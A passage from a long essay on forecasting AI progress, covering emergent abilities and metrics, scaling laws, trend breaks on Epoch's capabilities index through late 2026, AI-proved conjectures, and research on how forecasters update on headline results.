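GPT-3's scores suggest that the metric argument helps forecast an ability only after that ability has begun to improve. If p follows a power law like the one for loss, then so does the negative logarithm of accuracy, however many tokens the answer has. Fitting that power law to the three-digit addition scores of the 125-million and 6.7-billion-parameter models predicts under 3% for GPT-3. Fitting it to the 6.7-billion and 13-billion models predicts 82%, which is almost exactly right. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, as they were for ImageNet, and the smallest models'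 scores may be mostly lucky guesses.

Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test during training. Performance began to improve only when loss fell below a certain level, even when measured by the probability of the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random training seed. On an addition task, their results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, even on a continuous measure. If large models behave the same way, the size at which a skill appears may depend partly on luck, because a company usually trains only one model of each size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes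 on several continuous measures at once.

These results make "mirage" too strong a word to apply to every jump, but they don't refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who allowed that some jumps might be real. The metric that exaggerates a jump may also be the one that matters. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use a model that gets only most of the digits right, so for that person the ability arrives suddenly.

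### Predicting task scores since then

Average scores over many tasks are fairly predictable. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) found that overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU followed a fairly smooth S-shaped curve across models spanning five orders of magnitude in computing power.

Scores on single tasks are much less predictable than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. Among the other 28, some scores jumped suddenly, some got worse as loss fell, some rose and then fell again, and some showed no trend.

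Changing the test conditions could also change the pattern. On a common-sense test, models in one study improved and then got worse, while models in another study, which used a different number of answer choices, improved steadily. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared across a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues concluded that researchers should check for a predictable trend on each task, in their own set-up, before relying on it. They added that better methods might remove some of the difficulty.

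Newer methods use information that the average loss leaves out. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, it was 44% better than the usual curve based on average loss. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) considers the amount of relevant material in the prompt as well as the amount of training computation. This suits GPT-3 well, because its scores depended on both its size and the examples in the prompt. Neither method lets a forecaster list the skills that the next model will have. She must still choose a task and have some earlier results for it.

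### What people concluded in 2020

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, notes that the specialists who took part found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

Branwen (2020), in *The scaling hypothesis*, went further, arguing that neural networks would keep becoming more general and gain new abilities as they were trained with more data and computing power. According to the strong version of the hypothesis, intelligence is little more than simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale.

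One of GPT-3's failures was a good test of this view. In the Word in Context test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was the cause, and suggested building a model that reads in both directions. But PaLM, a Google model from 2022 trained with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, beat chance without that change. Branwen later wrote in *scaling hypothesis revisited* that "the curves have not bent". The strong version of the view is harder to judge, because later systems such as o3 also learned to reason at length before answering, so their abilities can't be attributed to scale alone.

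Lukas Finnveden made a more cautious attempt in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. The laws for loss could not directly give benchmark scores, so he plotted the eight models' scores against their losses and extended the curves. Scores on most benchmarks improved smoothly and at similar rates as loss fell, but arithmetic was among the exceptions. Epoch AI found a smooth curve for average scores, which supports his approach, though Lourie and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust such a curve for any one benchmark.

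Using these curves to forecast costs or dates was riskier, because it also required estimating how much computing a given loss would take. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most extra computing power into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed the earlier Gopher with similar computing power and a quarter of the parameters, by training on more text. A commenter on Finnveden's follow-up post, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, estimated by eye that 10²⁵ operations would now achieve what would have taken 10²⁷ under the old scaling laws. If that was even roughly right, a forecaster could have accurately predicted the scores at a given loss but expected models to reach them years too late.

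In a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017), Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes on AI forecasting, compared GPT-2 and GPT-3 to AlphaGo Zero, another simple design that beat specialised programs. He was less sure that OpenAI had pulled far ahead of everyone else. A year later he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its rivals. That lead is longer than the five or six months by which GPT-3's size was ahead of the trend, but he counted only systems that rivals had released, and they may have had better ones that they kept private.

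Shortly before GPT-3, a group of language researchers cited diminishing returns in arguing against expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude. A recent doubling in model size had added only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. At that rate, going from the previous record holder's 17 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion would have added about five points. GPT-3 gained eight without any examples in the prompt and 18 with them. The researchers were roughly right about the returns to size, but they had not allowed for a better way of using the model. Most of the 18-point gain came from the prompt format rather than from size. With examples, a version of GPT-3 with only 2.7 billion parameters scored 78%, ten points above the old record.

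A later sceptic, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, predicted in *larger language models may disappoint you* that bigger models would enable wonderful new things but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. The post also predicted that they would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that little would come of it. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which showed that the forecast was wrong about AI systems built on language models. It is less clearly wrong about the effect of size alone, because the systems that do mathematics well have had much more added than parameters.

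### Separating the two updates

A forecaster in 2020 who expected much from a still larger model had to believe both that loss would keep following the curve and that lower loss would bring useful new skills. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published that January, provided evidence for the first belief but explicitly left the second open.

Suppose that before January she gave a 40% chance that loss would keep falling smoothly over the next hundredfold increase in computing power, and a 30% chance that broad new skills would follow if it did. (These figures and the likelihoods below are invented.) She would then have put the chance of both at 12%. If the paper raised the first figure to 80% and left the second unchanged, the chance of both would double to 24%.

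GPT-3 tested both beliefs. Its loss was a real test because Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that their laws would contradict each other, and so have to fail, at or before 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If a loss as close to the curve as GPT-3's was eight times as likely with the law still working as with the law starting to fail, she should have raised her 80% to 97%. That alone would have raised the combined chance only from 24% to 29%.

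GPT-3's skills should have changed her forecast more than its loss did. If results like GPT-3's had a 60% chance in a world where lower loss brings broad new skills and a 10% chance in one where it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 6, and her 30% for the first world should have become 72%. The combined chance then rises to 70%. If she updated on the loss before the skills, the January paper should have added 12 points, GPT-3's loss 5 and its skills 41. Someone who had missed the January paper would have had to make the whole change in May, and might have seen a sudden break even though some of the evidence had been available for months.

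GPT-3 was also better evidence about AI in general than the earlier game programs. In 2016 Brundage had objected that DeepMind's methods produced a separate narrow system for each task. GPT-3 translated, answered questions and added numbers with a single set of weights, and little besides the prompts had been designed for those tasks. If such a system was twice as likely in a world where machines would do most paid work by 2040 as in one where they would not, a 20% forecast of that outcome should have risen to 33%. Many published forecasts did move earlier in the following years. A larger change would have been hard to defend in May 2020, because GPT-3 got fewer than one in 200 right when asked to reverse the letters of a word, and had only just begun to beat chance on a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another.

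## Telling a trend break from an unobserved trend

A forecaster who had missed the January 2020 paper on scaling laws could easily have mistaken GPT-3 for a break in the trend. Other results do break a trend. When a surprising score first appears, a forecaster often can't tell whether it breaks the trend or continues one she hadn't seen, although the two cases call for different forecasts.

A surprising score has five common explanations. It may be an error or a fluke, in which case later scores will return to the old trend. Progress may have jumped once and then resumed its old pace from a higher level. The pace may have changed. Someone may have used far more money or computing power than anyone before. Or progress may have been steady all along on a measure that nobody had plotted. Several of these can be true at once. AlphaGo, for example, had more hardware than its rivals and used a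 method that some of them were already trying.

### Why one score is not enough

A change-point model covers the first three explanations with a straight line that may break at some date:

score = a + b × t + J × A + c × A × (t − T).

Here t is time in years, a is the starting score and b is the old yearly gain. T is the date of the suspected break, and A is 0 up to that date and 1 after it. J is the one-time jump in level, and c is the change in the yearly gain. If J and c are both zero, there was no break.

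Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 50, 60, 70 and 80 in years 1 to 4, so a forecaster expects 90 in year 5, but the score is 100. If a break came just after the year 4 score, she can conclude only that J + c = 10, where J is the jump and c is the change in the yearly gain. There could have been a jump of ten points, a doubling of the yearly gain from 10 to 20, or a jump of five points with a new gain of 15. The extra ten points could also be a fluke. She needs scores from later years to tell these explanations apart.

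| Year | Fluke | One-time jump | Doubled yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| 7 | 110 | 120 | 140 |
| 8 | 120 | 130 | 160 |

Suppose scores scatter around their trend line in a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, and the year 6 score is 108. A one-time jump makes that score about 16 times as probable as a doubling of the gain does, but only about three times as probable as a fluke does. If the year 7 score is 123, the two scores together favour the jump over the fluke by about 80 to 1. With a standard deviation of ten points, they would favour it by only 3 to 1, and she would have to wait for a third or fourth score.

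Even a good fit doesn't identify the cause. A jump looks the same on the graph whether it came from a new idea, a bigger budget or a steady trend crossing a threshold.

### The break of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale, using a method that grew out of the Rosetta Stone paper. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

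Epoch AI fitted a change-point model to the 17 record scores between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose the one that left the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards. Adding a break can never make the fit worse, so Epoch also used two standard measures that penalise the extra flexibility. They favoured the break by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1, which is good but not overwhelming evidence. The 90% intervals were wide, running from March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date and from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the new pace to the old.

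Epoch AI's first analysis required the two lines to meet, which sets J to zero, so it could detect a change of pace but not a jump. In a later analysis, Epoch fitted one line to the records of reasoning models, such as o3, and another to the records of other models. The first rises by 14 points a year and the second by 6. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the reasoning-model line is 4.7 points above the other, so there seems to have been a jump as well as a change of pace. If the lines have to meet, the only way to fit a jump is to start the faster line early, which may be why the first analysis put the break in April, five months before any reasoning model came out.

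The records that followed show how long a forecaster might have needed to tell a trend break from an unobserved trend. The last column compares each score with the old trend, extended at its original rate.

| Model | Released | Score | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 4.0 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 8.5 |
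| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 10.7 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 11.6 |

At the start of April 2025, the gap had hardly changed for more than three months, as if progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Then o3 widened it by two points in about two weeks. A forecaster at the time also had less information than the table suggests, because Epoch drew the old line partly from models released after September 2024. And Epoch didn't compare the broken line with a smooth exponential curve. If progress had been speeding up gradually, two straight lines might still have fitted it well.

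A second metric gives some support. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch found that the growth of these horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. But the individual estimates are very imprecise. The last one in Epoch's data, for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, is 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225. The August estimate for GPT-5, 137 minutes, lies inside that interval, so these two estimates alone can't establish that the horizon grew between August and November.

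### Four ways to look for an unobserved trend

The forecaster can look for earlier results on the same metric or a closely related one. If the new score lies on a line through them, progress was steady and people had not been watching. Neural networks, for example, won contests before 2012 while most vision researchers were paying no attention. But the forecaster may choose which old results to include after seeing the new one, which could bias the comparison. Old data can also be so imprecise that almost any line fits. For example, Epoch's extended data give one small Meta model from 2022 a score of 50, with an interval from 10 to 119.

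She can also plot scores against computing power or money instead of time. If a result is early by the calendar but on trend for the computing power or money used, a bigger budget probably explains it. A bigger budget doesn't seem to explain the 2024 break. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since, so scores sped up while hardware growth slowed. This is only a rough check, because laboratories can change how much of their hardware they use for training.

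Plotting scores against dollars can mislead in the other direction, because prices fall so fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Almost any new system will therefore look like a breakthrough when plotted against last year's systems on such a graph.

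Sometimes a leap disappears on a smoother measure, as GPT-3's leaps did when researchers looked at its loss. Epoch's index can serve as the smoother measure for individual benchmarks. As models rise on the index, their expected score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, so a rise of a few points on the index can mean a huge gain on a benchmark that is in the steep part of its curve. But an average can look smooth even when one skill has changed abruptly.

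How quickly rivals match a result is also evidence. If several match it within weeks, they were probably close already, and the leader was only slightly ahead on a shared trend. A long lead suggests that the leader had something the others lacked. GPT-4 held the record on Epoch's index for almost a year from March 2023, whereas between September 2024 and June 2026 a new record came every 53 days on average. But rivals can also catch up by copying. DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-mini's score in just over four months, yet the 2024 break was real. A long lead may also mean only that nobody else was trying to match the result.

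### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169. At 14 points a year, five points is about four months of progress. OpenAI had launched Astra by 5 September, at least nine weeks earlier, so Fable 5.2 was at most about two months ahead of that pace.

Fable 5.2 looks earlier when measured from the trend line. The line Epoch fitted to its September data gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was six points above the line, or five months early, and at the upper edge of the interval. The two answers differ because Astra was already more than three points above the line. Bogaart and colleagues called the jump notable but "just one data point".

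Some of those six points may come from a shift in the scale, since Epoch refits all models' scores when new results come in. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Fable 5.1 had 166 by late October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and Astra had 169 by November. Epoch also adopted a new statistical method in November, explained in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), but it moved strong models' scores by only about one point on average. If the top of the scale has risen by two or three points since September, Fable 5.2 is only three or four points above the line and well inside the interval. Its lead over Astra is more reliable, because Epoch published both scores together.

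Spending may explain much of the rest. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 also led another index, run by the company Artificial Analysis, but produced almost four times as much output as the median model and cost $26.54 a task. If the cost of a given score falls 13-fold a year, paying four times as much buys that score about 6½ months sooner, which is longer than Fable 5.2's whole lead over the trend. This calculation probably overstates the effect of spending, because earlier record-holders were also expensive. A fairer test would plot every record against its own cost per task.

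OpenAI caught up within eight days. By 17 November, its GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described the two as the top models on the index. OpenAI can't have built a new model in that time, so both companies must already have been near this level. A discovery unique to Anthropic is therefore unlikely, but the whole industry may have sped up.

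Later records should help settle this. The September line reaches about 175 in May 2027. If Fable 5.2 marked a one-time jump, the record should be about 181 by then. If the pace has doubled since November, it should be about 188. A record still near 174 would suggest that the November scores were flukes or came slightly earlier than the old trend predicted.

A forecast for AI in general should move less than a forecast for the index. Hong also tried both models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from the index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Progress may be steady on the well-defined tests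 that the index measures but much slower on messy work.

### A second speed-up, or the first one arriving late

METR has looked for a more recent break using a series of models. From August to October 2026, its staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

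METR could also check spending from inside Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

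The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a simpler explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The 2024 break was OpenAI's, because Anthropic's models did not speed up then. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, as OpenAI's had a year earlier. In this account, each company has doubled its pace once, rather than the industry's record doubling its pace twice. Anthropic may simply have been later to train reasoning models on a large scale.

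Epoch's public scores support the date of Anthropic's trend break. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then about 22 a year until June 2026. These scores can't establish the cause, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's new pace should stay roughly constant, and OpenAI should not speed up again. If AI assistance is responsible, Anthropic should keep accelerating as its models improve, and other companies with equally good models should speed up too.

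### The proofs of October and November 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, beating the standard approximate methods even slightly is as hard as solving a large class of problems with no known fast method. An AI-aided proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this claim about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859.

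Nobody could have predicted these results from a graph of famous conjectures proved by AI, because a count that stays at zero doesn't show how near the first success is. But several other series were rising beforehand.

The clearest series was FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026. GPT-5.5, released in April, reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, reached 88%. The first score may predate Epoch's June corrections, so it may not be strictly comparable with the last. More importantly, scores were close to the ceiling by June, so the benchmark could measure little further progress in the four months before the October proof.

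Epoch's separate index for mathematics has no ceiling. Lee reported a record score of 170 for Astra in mathematics, six points higher than its score in software engineering. Progress on the Erdős problems was another sign, as AI went from a few minor solutions in December 2025 to the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. A monthly record of the hardest open problem solved would have shown a steep climb, though there is no agreed scale for difficulty. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to Epoch's data on mathematics preprints that disclose the use of AI, but the number of such preprints can grow without any improvement in the models.

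No one could have used these series to predict which conjecture would be proved or in which month. Tracking partial progress on the Unique Games Conjecture would not have helped much either, since Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. But a forecaster could still have expected a proof of some famous problem. Someone who in September gave each of 30 such problems a 3% chance of being proved by the end of November (invented figures) would have been 60% sure of seeing at least one proof.

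Anthropic's models also showed this ability. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, as The Quantum Insider reported that month. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model turned the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours. These results make the autumn proofs look more like a fast trend that few people had plotted than a leap by one company. But the right series to plot is easier to identify now than it was in September, when nobody knew how a FrontierMath score would translate into proofs of open conjectures.

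### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

The best-known open question in computer science is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Nearly all experts think it can't, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved it as of early December 2026. Two complexity theorists who believe P ≠ NP drew opposite conclusions from the autumn's results.

On 25 November, after a week of new AI results in the field, Aaronson wrote on his blog that he felt "in my bones" for the first time that a proof "is not far". Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026) that he sees no good approach to the problem. He kept to an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

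Aaronson was in effect extending a trend in which AI solves harder and harder problems in his field. Fortnow was asking what a proof resolving P versus NP might be built from. The Unique Games proof weakens Fortnow's reason, because its central construction was new and the lack of a promising approach beforehand turned out to be a poor guide. But Aaronson's trend has no measure of difficulty. The solved problems are, by definition, the ones that present systems could solve, and nobody knows how much harder P versus NP is.

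Neither man gave yearly probabilities. Suppose Aaronson's view implies a 20% chance of a proof each year and Fortnow's implies 1%. A proof next year would favour Aaronson by 20 to 1, while a year without one would favour Fortnow by about 1.24 to 1. About 14 years without a proof would favour Fortnow by 20 to 1.

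## How forecasters have reacted to headline results

It may take many years to learn whether Aaronson or Fortnow reacted better to the autumn's proofs. Psychologists can judge reactions sooner by giving people evidence whose correct weight is easy to calculate.

### Striking evidence and weak evidence

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), the psychologists Griffin and Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). They argued that people attend too much to strength and too little to weight.

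Suppose someone knows that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but not which side. Each head multiplies the odds that it favours heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Three heads in three tosses and ten heads in 17 both justify 77% confidence that the coin favours heads, but three out of three looks much more impressive. A headline result often resembles the three tosses, with an extreme score (high strength) and few trials (low weight). *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) reports two experiments in which strength and weight affected trading and prices in laboratory markets as well as the traders' confidence.

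Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, measured how people's errors depend on the likelihood ratio. They told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards at random. In a typical round, the green deck had more spades and the purple deck had more diamonds. Participants saw one card from the chosen deck and estimated the chance that the deck was green. The researchers varied the mix of suits to produce 16 strengths of evidence. For example, if spades made up 51% of the green deck and 49% of the purple one, a spade should have raised the estimate from 50% to only 51%.

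Participants moved too far when the correct answer was below 60%, and they treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. They didn't move far enough when the correct answer was 67% or more. The switch came at about 64%, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Earlier experiments had mostly found under-reaction, but they had rarely tested weak evidence. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people usually know which way to move but are unsure how far, so they move by a roughly middling amount.

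The researchers also fitted a formula to the answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76,

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The forecaster who read about AlphaGo in 2016 raised one probability from 5% to 60% and another from 20% to 22%. With the same evidence, someone who followed this formula would have gone from 5% to only 32% on a program beating the world's best Go player, and from 20% to 23% on machines doing most paid work. (The likelihood ratio for Go, 28.5, is slightly beyond the range of the experiment.) A typical person would therefore have moved too little on Go and too much on AI in general.

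Errors of one extra percentage point can add up over many headlines. Ten independent headlines with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each should raise a 20% forecast to 39%, but someone who applied the formula to each one separately would reach 52%. However, Augenblick and colleagues found that people who see several cards at once give too little weight to how many there are, so a reader who met all ten headlines together might stop short of 52%.

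The pattern also appeared outside card games. The researchers asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as an imaginary game progressed. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket has little effect on the outcome, and underreacted in the fourth. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, moved too much when the options had months to run, but not in the last two weeks. Most forecasts about AI in general are far from their deadlines, so overreaction is probably the greater danger. In another part of the card experiment, participants could pay for evidence, and they bought too much weak evidence and too little strong evidence. People who follow AI through daily news may be doing the same.

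### Small updates and good first forecasts

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 volunteers who forecast world events in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 481 questions stayed open for a median of 81 days, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2.

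| Forecaster's usual pattern | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent updates | 0.292 |
| Large, frequent updates | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent updates | 0.394 |
| Large, infrequent updates | 0.432 |

The average volunteer made two forecasts per question and changed the probability by 20 percentage points at a time. Volunteers who had finished in the top 2% of an earlier season made about five and changed the probability by 11 points at a time.

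Forecasters who deliberately shrank their updates would probably become less accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been 30% smaller, scores got worse by about 4%. Making the updates 20–30% larger improved scores by 0.3%. People who made small updates were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction. An hour of training improved accuracy and made updates 12% smaller. It included advice to start from base rates but no advice to make small updates. So a forecaster can improve her reaction to a headline more by working on her prior beforehand than by limiting her update when the headline appears.

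### A test for changing one's mind too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that works even when nobody knows how much the evidence was worth. Suppose a forecaster's probability is p today and will be p′ tomorrow. Conservation of expected evidence requires the possible values of p′ to average p. It follows that the expected squared change is

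E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p²,

where E means the average over everything that might happen. Her uncertainty can be measured by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The amount by which she should expect it to fall is

p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = E[p′²] − p²,

which is the same quantity. Every day's expected squared change therefore equals that day's expected fall in uncertainty. When the question resolves, no uncertainty is left, so over the whole life of the forecast her squared changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p).

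For example, the chance of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin is 25%. If the first toss is a tail, the probability drops to zero, and the squared change is 0.0625. If the first toss is a head, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so the squared changes total 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. Both cases are equally likely, so the average total is 0.1875, the same as 0.25 × 0.75.

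If a forecast starts at 30% and is updated rationally until the question resolves, its squared changes should add up to 0.21 on average (0.3 × 0.7). A move of ten percentage points adds 0.01, so that total allows 21 such moves, including any that make up the final move to 0% or 100%. It allows only two moves of 30 points, with 0.03 left over. If a forecaster's estimate moves up and down all year and regularly ends where it began, her uncertainty hasn't fallen, so all of that movement is excess.

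One series of forecasts seldom shows whether someone updates well, because the budget is only an average. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the budget is 0.25, but the lowest cut-off Augenblick and Rabin could prove for rejecting good updating with 95% confidence was 2.07, more than eight times as high. The test is more useful with many series. They applied it to 3,408 people's forecasts of 291 events, from the first years of the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others.

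This is compatible with the finding that slightly larger updates would have improved accuracy, because that finding concerned only the last forecast on each question, while the movement test counts every change. A forecaster can overreact to early news and still update too little at the end, as the basketball fans did.

Applying the test to AI requires a series of probabilities for one fixed event, but AI forecasters more often publish median dates, by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Augenblick and Rabin showed that there is no general limit on how much a series of expected values can reasonably move, because the right amount depends on how wide the range of possible values is. Median dates have the same problem, because a three-year change may be large or small depending on how confident the forecaster was.

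### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known shift in expert opinion came after ChatGPT and GPT-4. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers, the median date for machines that could outperform people at every task was 2060. By its 2023 survey, a year and a few months later, the median had dropped 13 years to 2047.

But respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated when machines would be able to do every human job, a similar-sounding milestone, and their median answer was 2116. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites both dates and notes that answers also depended heavily on whether people estimated the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability. The medians for the two definitions are 69 years apart, more than five times the shift between the surveys. Many respondents probably had no firm prior to update, and the surveys did not follow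 a fixed group of people. The fall from 2060 to 2047 is evidence that opinion moved, but it can't establish whether researchers overreacted.

### Forecasts for 2017 and 2025

Short-range forecasts are easier to judge because their outcomes are known sooner. In January 2018 Brundage scored the predictions he had made a year earlier. He used a version of the Brier score that gives values half as large as the original, where lower is better. He scored 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by always answering 50%. His calculation includes a forecast he had said he would leave out, and without it his score is 0.21.

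Brundage made three of the forecasts by extending graphs of the best scores on Atari games. All three came true, with a Brier score of 0.12. The other eight scored about 0.25, no better than guessing. He based some of those on conversations with a few optimistic experts, or on a sense that a field was "hot", and all his errors overestimated progress. The Atari forecasts are a strong result for extrapolation, but Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped him check the outcomes, pointed out that the winning systems used far more computing power than earlier ones. If Brundage had specified equal computing power, all three forecasts would have been wrong and their score would have been 0.45.

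Epoch AI reviewed a larger set of predictions, from 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the end of 2024. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so some people answered before its scores were available.

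| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, even though the released version of o3 had scored only about 10%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Epoch concluded from the reasons people gave that many had not extended the existing trend and had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on the test.

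Forecasters had been too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but their reasons were sound and the shortfall might have been chance, so Epoch saw little need for the group as a whole to change its views. Individuals might have more to learn. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 had predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so a year of benchmark results hardly helped to decide between early and late dates for general AI. Some people with late dates also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that they mean much.

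The forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when $6.4 billion would have been more accurate. But many forecasters had assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

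### The disappointment over GPT-5

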